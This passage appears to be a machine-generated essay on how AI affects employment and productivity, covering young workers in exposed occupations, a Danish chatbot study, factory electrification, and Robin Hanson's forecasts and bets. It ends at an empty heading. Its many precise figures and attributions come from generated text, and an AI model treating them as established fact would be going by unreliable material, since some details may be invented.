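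Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the decline was in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

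The 19% is a relative figure, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If a graduate who would have gone into customer service becomes a care worker instead, that lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, so the move counts twice in the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

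Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. One would expect this if a technology were beginning to reduce the need for workers, because leaving a vacancy unfilled is cheaper and less unpleasant than firing someone. Suppose a tenth of the people in an occupation leave each year and employers normally replace them all. If employers hire a fifth fewer, the occupation shrinks by 2% in the first year without any layoffs, so layoff figures would not reveal the decline. The occupation's unemployment rate might not rise much either, since people who never got a job in it are not counted among its unemployed.

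In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic found that unemployment had not risen among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found hints of slower hiring, but described the 14% relative decline as barely statistically significant and thought it might be a measurement error in the survey.

### Interest rates and the Danish comparison

ChatGPT came out while central banks were quickly raising interest rates, which discourages firms from expanding. Many technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. A fall in hiring that started in late 2022 could therefore be due to language models, to these other conditions, or to both.

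Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answered this objection in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and again in August. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. High rates don't obviously explain why young workers suffered but experienced ones in the same occupations did not, or why the declines vary with how people use AI.

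The researchers did not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and they acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they control for education. This might mean that something else is hurting graduates, or it might reflect how AI works, since language models are best at the written knowledge that people learn in college. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, with most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration.

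A Danish study gives the best reason to doubt that it did. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to matter most, including software developers, journalists and customer support staff. Their late-2024 survey had answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, which they linked to government records of pay and hours. They could then compare people who used chatbots with similar people who did not:

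effect = (change in pay among users) − (change in pay among non-users)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as higher interest rates, cancels out. The estimates for earnings, hours and wages all centered on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day.

Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, supplied their own versions and offered training, 93% of workers had tried chatbots at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot had written. Users were also slightly more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few switched to affect the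 average.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was declining in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had cut their hiring of young people no more than other workplaces had, which would be surprising if AI were causing the decline.

The Danish comparison may understate AI's effects. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is partly between more use and less use. It would also miss the effect on hiring if firms stopped taking on juniors because they expected AI to improve, and the effect on firms that lost business to rivals that used AI better. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before models could do long tasks on their own, and the American gap has widened since. So the Danish results are strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on pay and hours, but weaker evidence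 about the models of 2026.

### Call centers and the demand for cheaper work

Call centers should be among the first workplaces where AI reduces employment, because so much of the work is scripted conversation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a decline, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

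People who left these jobs did not usually move up. Only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Call center employment in the Philippines, which has one of the largest such industries, nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the doubling shows little about the effect of language models. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* does describe continued growth abroad, though worldwide employment can fall while work moves to cheaper countries.

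Growth and automation are compatible because cheaper service can attract more customers. If AI multiplies each worker's output by *A*, the price falls in the same proportion, and each 1% fall in price raises demand by about *e*%, then

workers needed afterwards = (workers needed before) × *A*^(*e* − 1)

Suppose AI lets each worker handle 25% more calls, so *A* = 1.25. The center then needs about 11% fewer workers if *e* = 0.5, but about 12% more if *e* = 1.5. The technology is the same in both cases, so a change in employment does not show how capable the machines are. The economist Ilian Mihov gave the example of radiologists. AI was supposed to make them redundant, but he said they are in greater demand because each can now read many more scans. 冯 (2026) reported the remark for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?").

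### Output and productivity

AI has raised spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data center boom. He found that data center spending had reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026. But about one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which is not American output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he included the rise in AI share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend, he estimated that GDP was about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower.

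In 2025 Furman had published a much larger estimate. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's finding that nearly all American growth in early 2025 came from investment in data centers and information technology. Furman got that figure by leaving the investment out of GDP. The newer estimate better measures what AI has changed, because it accounts for the imports that came with the investment and for the other investment that lower interest rates would have encouraged in its place.

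These effects come from building AI, so they are little evidence of how well AI does anyone's job. But they make the employment figures harder to interpret. An unemployment rate 0.3 points lower means that roughly half a million Americans had work because of the boom, so AI could have displaced about as many people without unemployment rising.

Output per hour of work is a more direct test. By Furman's count, reported by 冯, it has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. AI may have added about half a percentage point of that total, roughly one-thirtieth of the growth. Furman's best guess for future growth was about 2.5% a year, above the normal 1.5% but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In November he still called the signs of AI in the productivity figures "debatable and not large".

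Others are more doubtful. The think tank EIG notes that productivity growth sped up while AI investment was still small, so AI was probably not the only initial cause. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the improvement disappears after adjusting for hours and for how intensively firms use what they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also thought that the pickup mostly predated generative AI, and that generative AI's effects on employment were small and mixed. But instead of drawing Hanson's conclusion, they expected AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and thought "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us".

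The measurements are also poor. RAND notes that free chatbots hardly count towards GDP. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the results were less robust when they assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread.

Large gains in particular uses of AI can coexist with a small gain across the economy. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but a median gain of around 30% in two specific uses, according to Fortune (2026). If a tenth of firms gained 30% on a tenth of their work, the whole economy would gain only 0.3%. Furman wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did at the White House. He told reporters that perhaps one firm in ten had worked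 out how to get large gains from AI, that most had not seriously tried, and that some had become less productive while they learned.

### What a small effect implies for the next ten years

If the effects continue at their present rate, AI will barely change total employment. Employment in the most exposed jobs in the ADP sample fell about 2% behind the average in 43 months, and ten more years at that pace would leave it about 7% behind. Young workers would do much worse. Their employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind by almost 6% a year, and another decade at that rate would widen the gap from 19% to about 55%.

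The other possibility is a threshold, where a job survives until machines can do nearly all of its tasks. Suppose 100 people do a job made up of ten tasks that each take a tenth of the day. When machines take over five tasks, each worker can spend the whole day on the other five and produce twice as much. Whether anyone loses their job depends on how much more customers want. In the table, customers either want no more than before or buy more as the price falls, up to five times as much.

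| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Jobs left if demand is fixed | Jobs left if demand can grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | No workers needed | 0 | 0 |

Suppose machines do two of the tasks at the end of 2026 and take over one more each year. Ten people lose their jobs every year if demand is fixed, but if demand grows, no one loses a job until the end of 2032, and then all 100 jobs disappear over the next two years. With growing demand, employment in 2031 would still be the same as in 2026, and someone using Hanson's argument would still conclude that automation was far away. If machines took over a task only every two years, the job losses would begin after 2038.

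Wages would not give a reliable warning either. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that when machines take over some tasks, skill at the remaining ones becomes more valuable. Pay could therefore rise up to the threshold. The same was true in Hanson's 2008 model, so his own theory is a reason not to rely on precursor trends in employment and pay.

Unlike employment, productivity changes early in the example. Automating two of the ten tasks raises output per worker by 25%, and output per worker rises fivefold before the first job disappears. American output per hour has grown by less than 25% since 2019 from all causes together, so the average American job is probably far from having its eighth task automated, at least in the way firms work now. This slow growth supports Hanson better than stable employment does. But firms may be slow to adopt what models can already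 do, and if they catch up all at once, several tasks could be automated together.

Occupations also reach the threshold at different times. Call centers may be reaching theirs already, while an electrician still does almost every task by hand. If the dates are well spread out, total employment will fall gradually even though each occupation collapses quickly, and the early collapses will serve as the precursors that Hanson expects. There will be no such precursors if many occupations reach the threshold together, which Hanson saw no particular reason to expect in 2015. There is now a reason to expect it, because a single language model works on tasks from most office jobs, and Mertens and colleagues found that successive models improved at nearly all of those tasks at once.

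## Why useful technologies can spread slowly

Employment and productivity figures would also barely change if language models were very capable but firms had not yet adapted their work to them. Hanson argued this in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on Overcoming Bias whose title uses "GPT" to mean general purpose technology. The post probably dates from spring 2025, since readers commenting on it discussed the scenario *AI 2027*, released that April, and put OpenAI's value at $300 billion.

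Hanson grouped AI with steam, electricity and personal computers. Firms got most of the value from those technologies only after they had reorganised their work and built up the other equipment, software and skills that made them useful. This took decades, so he concluded that AI would also take decades to have an effect large enough to notice in the statistics for GDP growth or workforce participation. He granted that millions of people were already paying about $10 a month for language models and spending many hours with them.

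Hanson's model was the dot-com boom. In the late 1990s many people said that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete, and economists such as Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian answered that old principles explained much of the new economy. Hanson thought these economists had been basically right, because the internet's effects were big but took much longer to arrive than enthusiasts had said.

In this argument, the promised change comes late, whereas in the argument about automation booms it never comes. Hanson used both arguments in the same post, and expected the current boom in shares and excitement to end "soon".

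### Does AI belong in the class?

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), by the economic historians David and Wright, gives four criteria from earlier work for a general purpose technology. Such a technology has much room for improvement, has a broad range of uses, goes into many products and processes, and combines well with other technologies. AI seems to meet all four criteria. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, contrasts such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated.

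The first premise is fairly safe, but it doesn't establish much. Economists have called waterwheels, railways, lasers and the internet general-purpose technologies, and David and Wright worried that the concept was getting out of hand. Technologies in such a broad class need not spread at the same speed. The cause of a long delay is better evidence for one, and it is easiest to see in the electrification of factories.

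### How American factories went electric

For most of the nineteenth century, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' accounts from the time to describe this system. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

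Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. By 1889 electric motors supplied only about a quarter of one percent of the power for factory machines. At first, owners usually replaced the steam engine with a big motor. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, kept its shafts, belts and pulleys and used one motor to turn the shafts for 1,200 looms and another to turn them for 500.

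Replacing the steam engine brought little gain because power was a small part of production costs. Fuel made up 0.5% to 3% of the total, and driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, probably made up about 5%. Even the improved electric systems that followed typically saved only 20% to 25% of the coal, which lowered total cost by at most 0.75%. In large plants, electricity could cost more than steam because big steam engines were fairly efficient and large amounts of current were expensive.

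In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A department could now stop its machines while the others kept running, and machines for related work could stand together.

The largest gains came from giving every machine its own motor and removing the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less handling. Overhead cranes could move through the space where the belts had been. Factories became brighter and cleaner, operators could control speeds more precisely, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin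 Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
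| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of the power, yet output per hour had grown no faster than before. It rose 12% in the ten years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten.

Crocker described the benefits in 1901, but they took until the 1920s to spread, partly because giving every machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing one. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Cheap power from electric utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing.

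Electricity does not fully explain the faster productivity growth of the 1920s. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped raise industrial wages and gave employers a reason to use labor more efficiently. Nobody counted how many factories had a motor on every machine, so Devine inferred when the change happened from technical journals, machine designs and the growth of the utilities. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

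### The computer lag

Computers also spread well before their benefits showed up. According to David and Wright, computers were about as widespread in the American economy of the late 1980s as electricity had been in its factories at the start of the twentieth century, yet productivity growth had fallen to historic lows. Firms tended to start with the uses that required the least reorganisation. They used personal computers to make reports look better, and often as terminals for an old mainframe. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, almost two decades after personal computers became popular.

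David and Wright warned against using past cases like these to predict when a new technology will raise productivity, because the speed depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. Someone who matched 2022 to 1883, for example, would expect AI's productivity surge to begin around 2058. The speed varied widely in their own evidence. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. The British could copy methods that American firms had spent decades working out. If a few firms learn how to organise their work around AI, others might likewise catch up in years rather than decades.

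### A billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. That is very fast adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone has redesigned production.

Suppose writing letters makes up 5% of the cost of handling an insurance claim. A chatbot that writes them for free cuts that cost by at most 5%. On its own, the chatbot is like the motor in the Taftville mill. The insurer could save far more if most claims were settled in minutes without passing through several employees, but it would have to change its software, its rules about who may approve a payment, and probably some jobs.

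Most firms seem to be at about that stage, judging by Furman's guess that only one in ten had worked out how to get large gains from AI. A reader of Hanson's post expected faster change because AI felt as though it was improving at least five times as fast as the internet had in the 1990s. Hanson replied that personal experience of the models was the wrong measure, and that using them to change big parts of the economy would be more relevant. He was right, and user numbers are the wrong measure for the same reason.

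### The objections under the post

One reader objected that the internet was a new way to communicate, while AI would probably be a cheap substitute for human brains by the end of the decade. Hanson answered that people had promised cheap substitutes for brains in every earlier automation boom too. Another reader replied that nobody had said this about the steam engine or the internet.

In his answer, Hanson changes the comparison without acknowledging it. His evidence for slow spread comes from steam, electricity and computers, which worked but took decades to produce their economic benefits. The promises of machines that could substitute for brains come from booms in which the machines couldn't do what people had hoped. Those failures are a reason to doubt that AI will soon substitute for a brain, but they aren't evidence of how quickly such a substitute would spread.

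Other critics thought products now spread faster. The business researcher Andrew McAfee expected generative AI to have quicker effects than steam or electricity because it travels over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson quoted this in the post and replied that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many people had found it hard. A reader brought up phone apps, which had changed daily life within about five years. Hanson answered that economic growth was no higher than it used to be, so he doubted that innovation in general had sped up.

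A reader called growth a noisy measure and noted that American output grew 21% between 2010 and 2020 while the population grew 7%. That is about 1.2% a year per person, below the long-run American average of about 2% that the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives in a paper on AI and growth in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. So the figures support Hanson's view of growth. They don't contradict the point about apps, because a product can reach everyone in five years and add little to output.

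The most important objection was that AI could do much of the reorganising itself. If it could, the main cause of the delay would shrink as the models improved. Hanson replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task of reorg work anytime soon".

The word "remotely" is too strong given what agents could do in late 2026. Much of reorganising an office is software work, such as connecting databases and rewriting the programs that pass cases between departments. Jones treats the rise in software engineers' productivity as having clearly happened, and OpenAI's agents were already completing a good share of small research tasks on their own. An agent that can write and test such software can do part of the reorganisation, the modern equivalent of redesigning the lathes.

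Hanson's answer still looks right for a different kind of task, deciding how the firm should work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Reorganising a firm is at least as open-ended. A manager may wait months to find out whether a new structure works, and needs the authority to make people follow it.

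The phrase "anytime soon" is harder to defend. If METR's time horizon kept doubling at its latest pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, around September 2028. The trend may not last, and it covers only tasks with checkable answers, but few people should be confident about what agents will be unable to do in 2029.

Old firms may not need to reorganise if new ones replace them. Devine notes that electric utilities found it easier to sell complete systems to manufacturers building new plants. A start-up can plan its work around agents from the first day without putting up a building, so software or marketing could change very quickly. New firms would help much less in hospitals, schools and government offices, where new competitors are rare. Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that such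 slow sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy over time, because less productive sectors generally do. He expects them to be slow to adopt AI or use it well.

### Fast models and slow institutions

Hanson wrote that he was following the technical details of this boom less closely than those of the last one, and that he didn't need to follow them more closely. Others accept his premise about slow organisations but still follow the models closely.

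Kapoor and colleagues are the clearest case. They call advanced AI a transformative general purpose technology and expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. But they also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, set out an earlier version of this view and counted even electricity and the internet as "normal".

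Kapoor and colleagues also treat the delay as something people can change, while Hanson treats the decades it lasts more as a fact about history. New drugs take years to reach patients partly because of clinical trials, so faster drug discovery by AI might make little difference on its own. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but ask how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

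In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan (2026) defended the comparison with earlier technologies "unless and until" there is a break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. He doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Hanson named no condition under which the comparison would fail in his post, though he listed statistics to watch.

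Economists can also expect long delays and still predict a much larger effect than Hanson does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for rich countries. At 4.5% an economy nearly doubles in fifteen years, while at 2% it grows by about a third. That difference would be noticeable without careful statistics, so their baseline contradicts Hanson's forecast even though they also rely on long delays.

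Jones, who took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic after finishing his paper, gives another reason for delay. The tasks in an economy depend on one another like links in a chain, so the ones people still do hold back the rest. This would slow growth even if every firm reorganised perfectly. He thinks it could delay a large acceleration for decades, but that growth might exceed 5% a year once machines had taken over nearly all the weak links.

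### The date of a different invention

When AI transforms the economy depends on when the necessary technology is invented and how long it then takes to spread. Hanson's post is about the spread. Even if today's language models take thirty years to have their full effect, a laboratory could build a machine five or a hundred years from now that replaces workers outright. The post therefore doesn't support his 2150 forecast, which is about when human-level AI will arrive.

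It also does not show that such a machine would spread slowly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view among people who work on AI that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving, although electricity and the internet took decades. A reader similarly told Hanson that AI as clever as a smart human, with cheap robot bodies, would surely have a quick effect. Hanson answered that he was "not at all sure".

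The factory case gives some support to readers who expect AI to spread faster. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little because powering the machines was only about 5% of production costs, so halving that expense would save 2.5%. Wages make up about 60% of all income, so a machine that did the same jobs at half the price would save around 30% without reorganizing any work. A firm could put it to work much as it takes on a new remote employee, with the same software and manager.

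Adoption would still take time, because suppliers would have to build the chips and power stations, and many employers would face legal limits or wait to see whether others had trouble. But with savings of that size, employers would have far more reason to hurry than the owner of a textile mill had in 1895. In Hanson's own 2008 model, growth also takes off within a few years of such machines arriving.

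## Hanson's bets and his insurance proposal

Hanson has also been willing to bet on his forecasts. Economists like bets because pundits can usually exaggerate a forecast without losing anything, but can expect to lose money if they exaggerate when setting odds. A bet also requires both sides to agree in advance on a test and a deadline.

### What odds reveal

Suppose a forecaster risks a stake *S* to win an amount *W*, and believes the chance of winning is *p*. The expected gain is

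*p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *S*

The break-even probability is the value of *p* that makes this zero:

*p* = *S* / (*S* + *W*)

In 2014 Hanson risked $1,200 to win $100, which makes financial sense only for someone at least 92.3% sure of winning (1,200 / 1,300). At odds of 20–1, the minimum is 95.2% (20/21). The person on the other side needs to believe only that the event has at least a 7.7% chance in the first case, or 4.8% in the second.

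The odds give a minimum for Hanson's confidence but no maximum, since he could have offered 20–1 whether he was 96% sure or 99.9% sure. People also bet small sums for fun or attention, so a $100 stake is weaker evidence of belief than a $10,000 one.

Winning a bet doesn't show that the winner reasoned well, either. Cowen made this complaint after a bet with Caplan on American unemployment, in a passage that Econlib quotes. He thought that settling a bet draws attention to the bettors' status and leaves the winner in a mood to celebrate. Caplan took the result to confirm that labor markets soon return to normal, but Cowen thought that was the premise Caplan should have been questioning.

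### The 2014 offers

In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) proposed four bets against the idea that machines were about to take many more jobs. He reasoned that if software could soon do those jobs, firms would buy much more of it, and more computers to run it. He would have preferred to bet on demand for software and on figures for the whole world, but he found those statistics hard to get, so he used American figures for hardware, wages and college degrees.

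| Hanson bet against this happening by 2025 | Value when he offered | Odds | His break-even probability | Taker | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware above 5% of the economy | 1.56% (2012) | 20–1 | 95.2% | @harryh on Twitter, for $50 | about 1.0% (2024) |
| Labor's share of income below 40% | 58% | 12–1 | 92.3% | Chris Hallquist, for $100 | about 55% (early 2025) |
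| Computing and engineering above 15% of college degrees | 7.9% (2010) | 8–1 | 88.9% | None reported | about 12% or 13% (2023) |
| More than 200,000 computing degrees a year | 43,000 (2010) | 10–1 | 90.9% | None reported | 112,720 (2022–23) |

Another Twitter user, Sam, thought Hanson's hardware odds were too generous to the sceptic and offered the same bet at 30–1, which requires 96.8% confidence.

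Hardware never came close to the threshold. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) series, American makers of computers and electronics added $228 billion of value in 2012 and $300 billion in 2024. The rest of the economy grew faster, so their share fell. (On the current figures the 2012 share was about 1.4%, probably because of later revisions.) To pass 5% in 2024, the industry would have needed to be roughly five times its actual size.

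Labor's share fell, but not nearly enough. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, put it at 54.1% of business output outside farming in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that it fell 1.4% over the preceding year, so the share was about 55% when the bet ended. It was still falling by 1.6% a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would reach 40% in about 2045.

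The degree bets were the closest. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelor's earners* reports that the number of people earning computing degrees more than doubled in nine years. At that growth rate, about 134,000 people would have earned one in 2025, well short of 200,000. Computing made up nearly 6% of all bachelor's degrees in 2022–23 and engineering roughly another 7%, so their combined share had risen more than halfway from 7.9% to 15%.

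On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note to the post, saying that he had won the bet but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". He did not say whether @harryh had paid. The hardware figures clearly show that Hanson won that bet too.

### What the thresholds could have detected

AI advanced a great deal between the offers and the deadline, including AlphaGo, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the four measures hardly registered it. This was partly because the progress had little economic effect and partly because these were poor measures of it.

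The hardware series was the least suitable. It records what American factories produce, whereas Hanson's reasoning was about what firms buy. Making chips in Taiwan for a data center in Virginia adds nothing to the American figure. Furman found that most of the extra spending on data centers went on imports. According to *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), a detailed table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, almost half of the hardware category in 2023 was instruments for navigation, measurement and medicine. Computers and chips together made up 0.5% of the economy. Their share would have had to grow almost ninefold to take the whole category past 5%.

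The same table has lines much closer to what Hanson wanted. Between 2016 and 2023, software publishers grew from 0.9% to 1.2% of the economy, and data processing and hosting grew from 0.5% to 0.9%, while hardware shrank from 1.3% to 1.1%. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT and reflects cloud computing generally. Still, a bet on those two lines would have tracked demand for software, which the hardware bet could not do. A bet on the whole information sector would have been less useful. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) series, the sector grew only from 5.2% of the economy in 2016 to 5.6% in late 2025, partly because broadcasting and telecommunications shrank while software grew.

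Labor's share is a better measure of whether machines are replacing people, but Hanson set a very low threshold to allow for the further decline he expected for reasons unrelated to automation. A fall from 58% to 40% in ten years would have been three times as large as the fall in the previous decade. If output and pay per worker had stayed the same, employers would have had to cut almost a third of all jobs.

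It isn't clear whether AI should raise or lower the number of computing degrees. More students choose the subject when programmers are in demand, but they would presumably avoid it if they expected machines to write the software. A sceptic could therefore win the bets while AI was taking over programming.

Bayes' rule shows how little Hanson's wins say about the date of human-level AI. Suppose one forecaster expects it around 2035 and another expects it around 2150. The first might have given a 95% chance that hardware would stay below 5% of the economy until 2025, and the second 99%. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely to be right, the result raises the probability of the later date from 50% to

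0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

The wins are much better evidence against people who expected machines to take a large share of jobs by 2025. Hanson was right about those people, some of whom had been very confident. His post also quoted Elon Musk's warning that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. None of the four bets tested that warning, because an AI could be dangerous without changing any of the figures they were based on.

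Hanson bet Tabarrok that revenue from products like GPT-3 would stay small, which was a much more direct test of the right question. Whether he lost depends on the bet's threshold and deadline, but OpenAI's sales alone have been much higher than he expected.

### Vanishing partners and worthless winnings

Hallquist's disappearance is a common hazard of informal bets, and it changes the break-even probability. If *d* is the chance that the loser will not pay, a bettor who would pay needs

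*p* = *S* / (*S* + (1 − *d*) × *W*)

With a 50% chance of never collecting the $100, Hanson needed to be 96% sure of winning, compared with 92.3% if he could count on the money. The risk of not being paid was mostly his, because a well-known professor who blogs under his own name is easier to find than most of the people who might bet against him.

Escrow, in which a third party holds both stakes, solves this problem but ties up the money. Hanson would have set aside $1,200 for ten years to earn $100, a return of 0.8% a year, while American prices rose by about a third. Over thirty years the cost is much larger, since $100 invested at 5% a year would grow to $432.

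The hardest problem with bets about AI is that money may be worth much less to the winner if the predicted event happens. In August 2026 three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. The odds are 4–1, so the break-even probability for MacAskill's side is 20%.

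But that calculation treats a dollar as equally useful in both cases. If a dollar after the explosion is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar without one, then the side betting on the explosion needs

*p* = *S* / (*S* + *v* × *W*)

The break-even probability rises from 20% to 33% if *v* is one-half, and to 71% if *v* is one-tenth. At the latter value, someone who thought explosive growth more likely than not could sensibly refuse 4–1 odds, so finding few takers for a sceptic's bet is weak evidence that nobody disagrees. But MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might still have good uses for money.

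If the winner expects to be dead, *v* is zero and no odds are good enough, so the pessimist has to receive the money first. Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky (Econlib, 2017). Yudkowsky got $100 immediately and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet on interest rates.

### Hanson's later offers

Hanson's later offers are less specific than his 2014 ones. In Return he offered to bet against human-level AI within thirty years, but named no odds, stake or test. The choice of test could move the date when AI counts as human-level by decades. The odds matter as much, since at even odds he would need to be only 50% sure, far less than "pretty sure" suggests.

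In 2025 a reader of Hanson's post on general purpose technologies suggested a bet on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade. Hanson replied that he would bet "they won't go far out of the usual ranges." Neither of them proposed any numbers. There seem to be no public terms for either offer, and no known taker.

"Usual ranges" could be read broadly. American unemployment reached about 10% in 1982 and 2009 and almost 15% in 2020. A rise from 5% to 10% would put more than eight million additional people out of work, and Hanson could fairly say that this was within the historical range. He could also lose the bet because of a pandemic or a banking crisis unrelated to AI.

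The growth bet shows how much detail a usable version would need. Moll and his opponents named the official data series and agreed to count only humans in the population, in case statisticians later include AI systems. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot trigger a payment. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and a neutral arbiter will settle disputes. They adjust the payments for inflation and rely on reputation rather than escrow.

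All this makes the bet easy to settle, but a very large change could fall short of the threshold. If output per person grew 10% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, it would almost double, and the side betting against explosive growth would still win.

### Freddie deBoer's seventeen conditions

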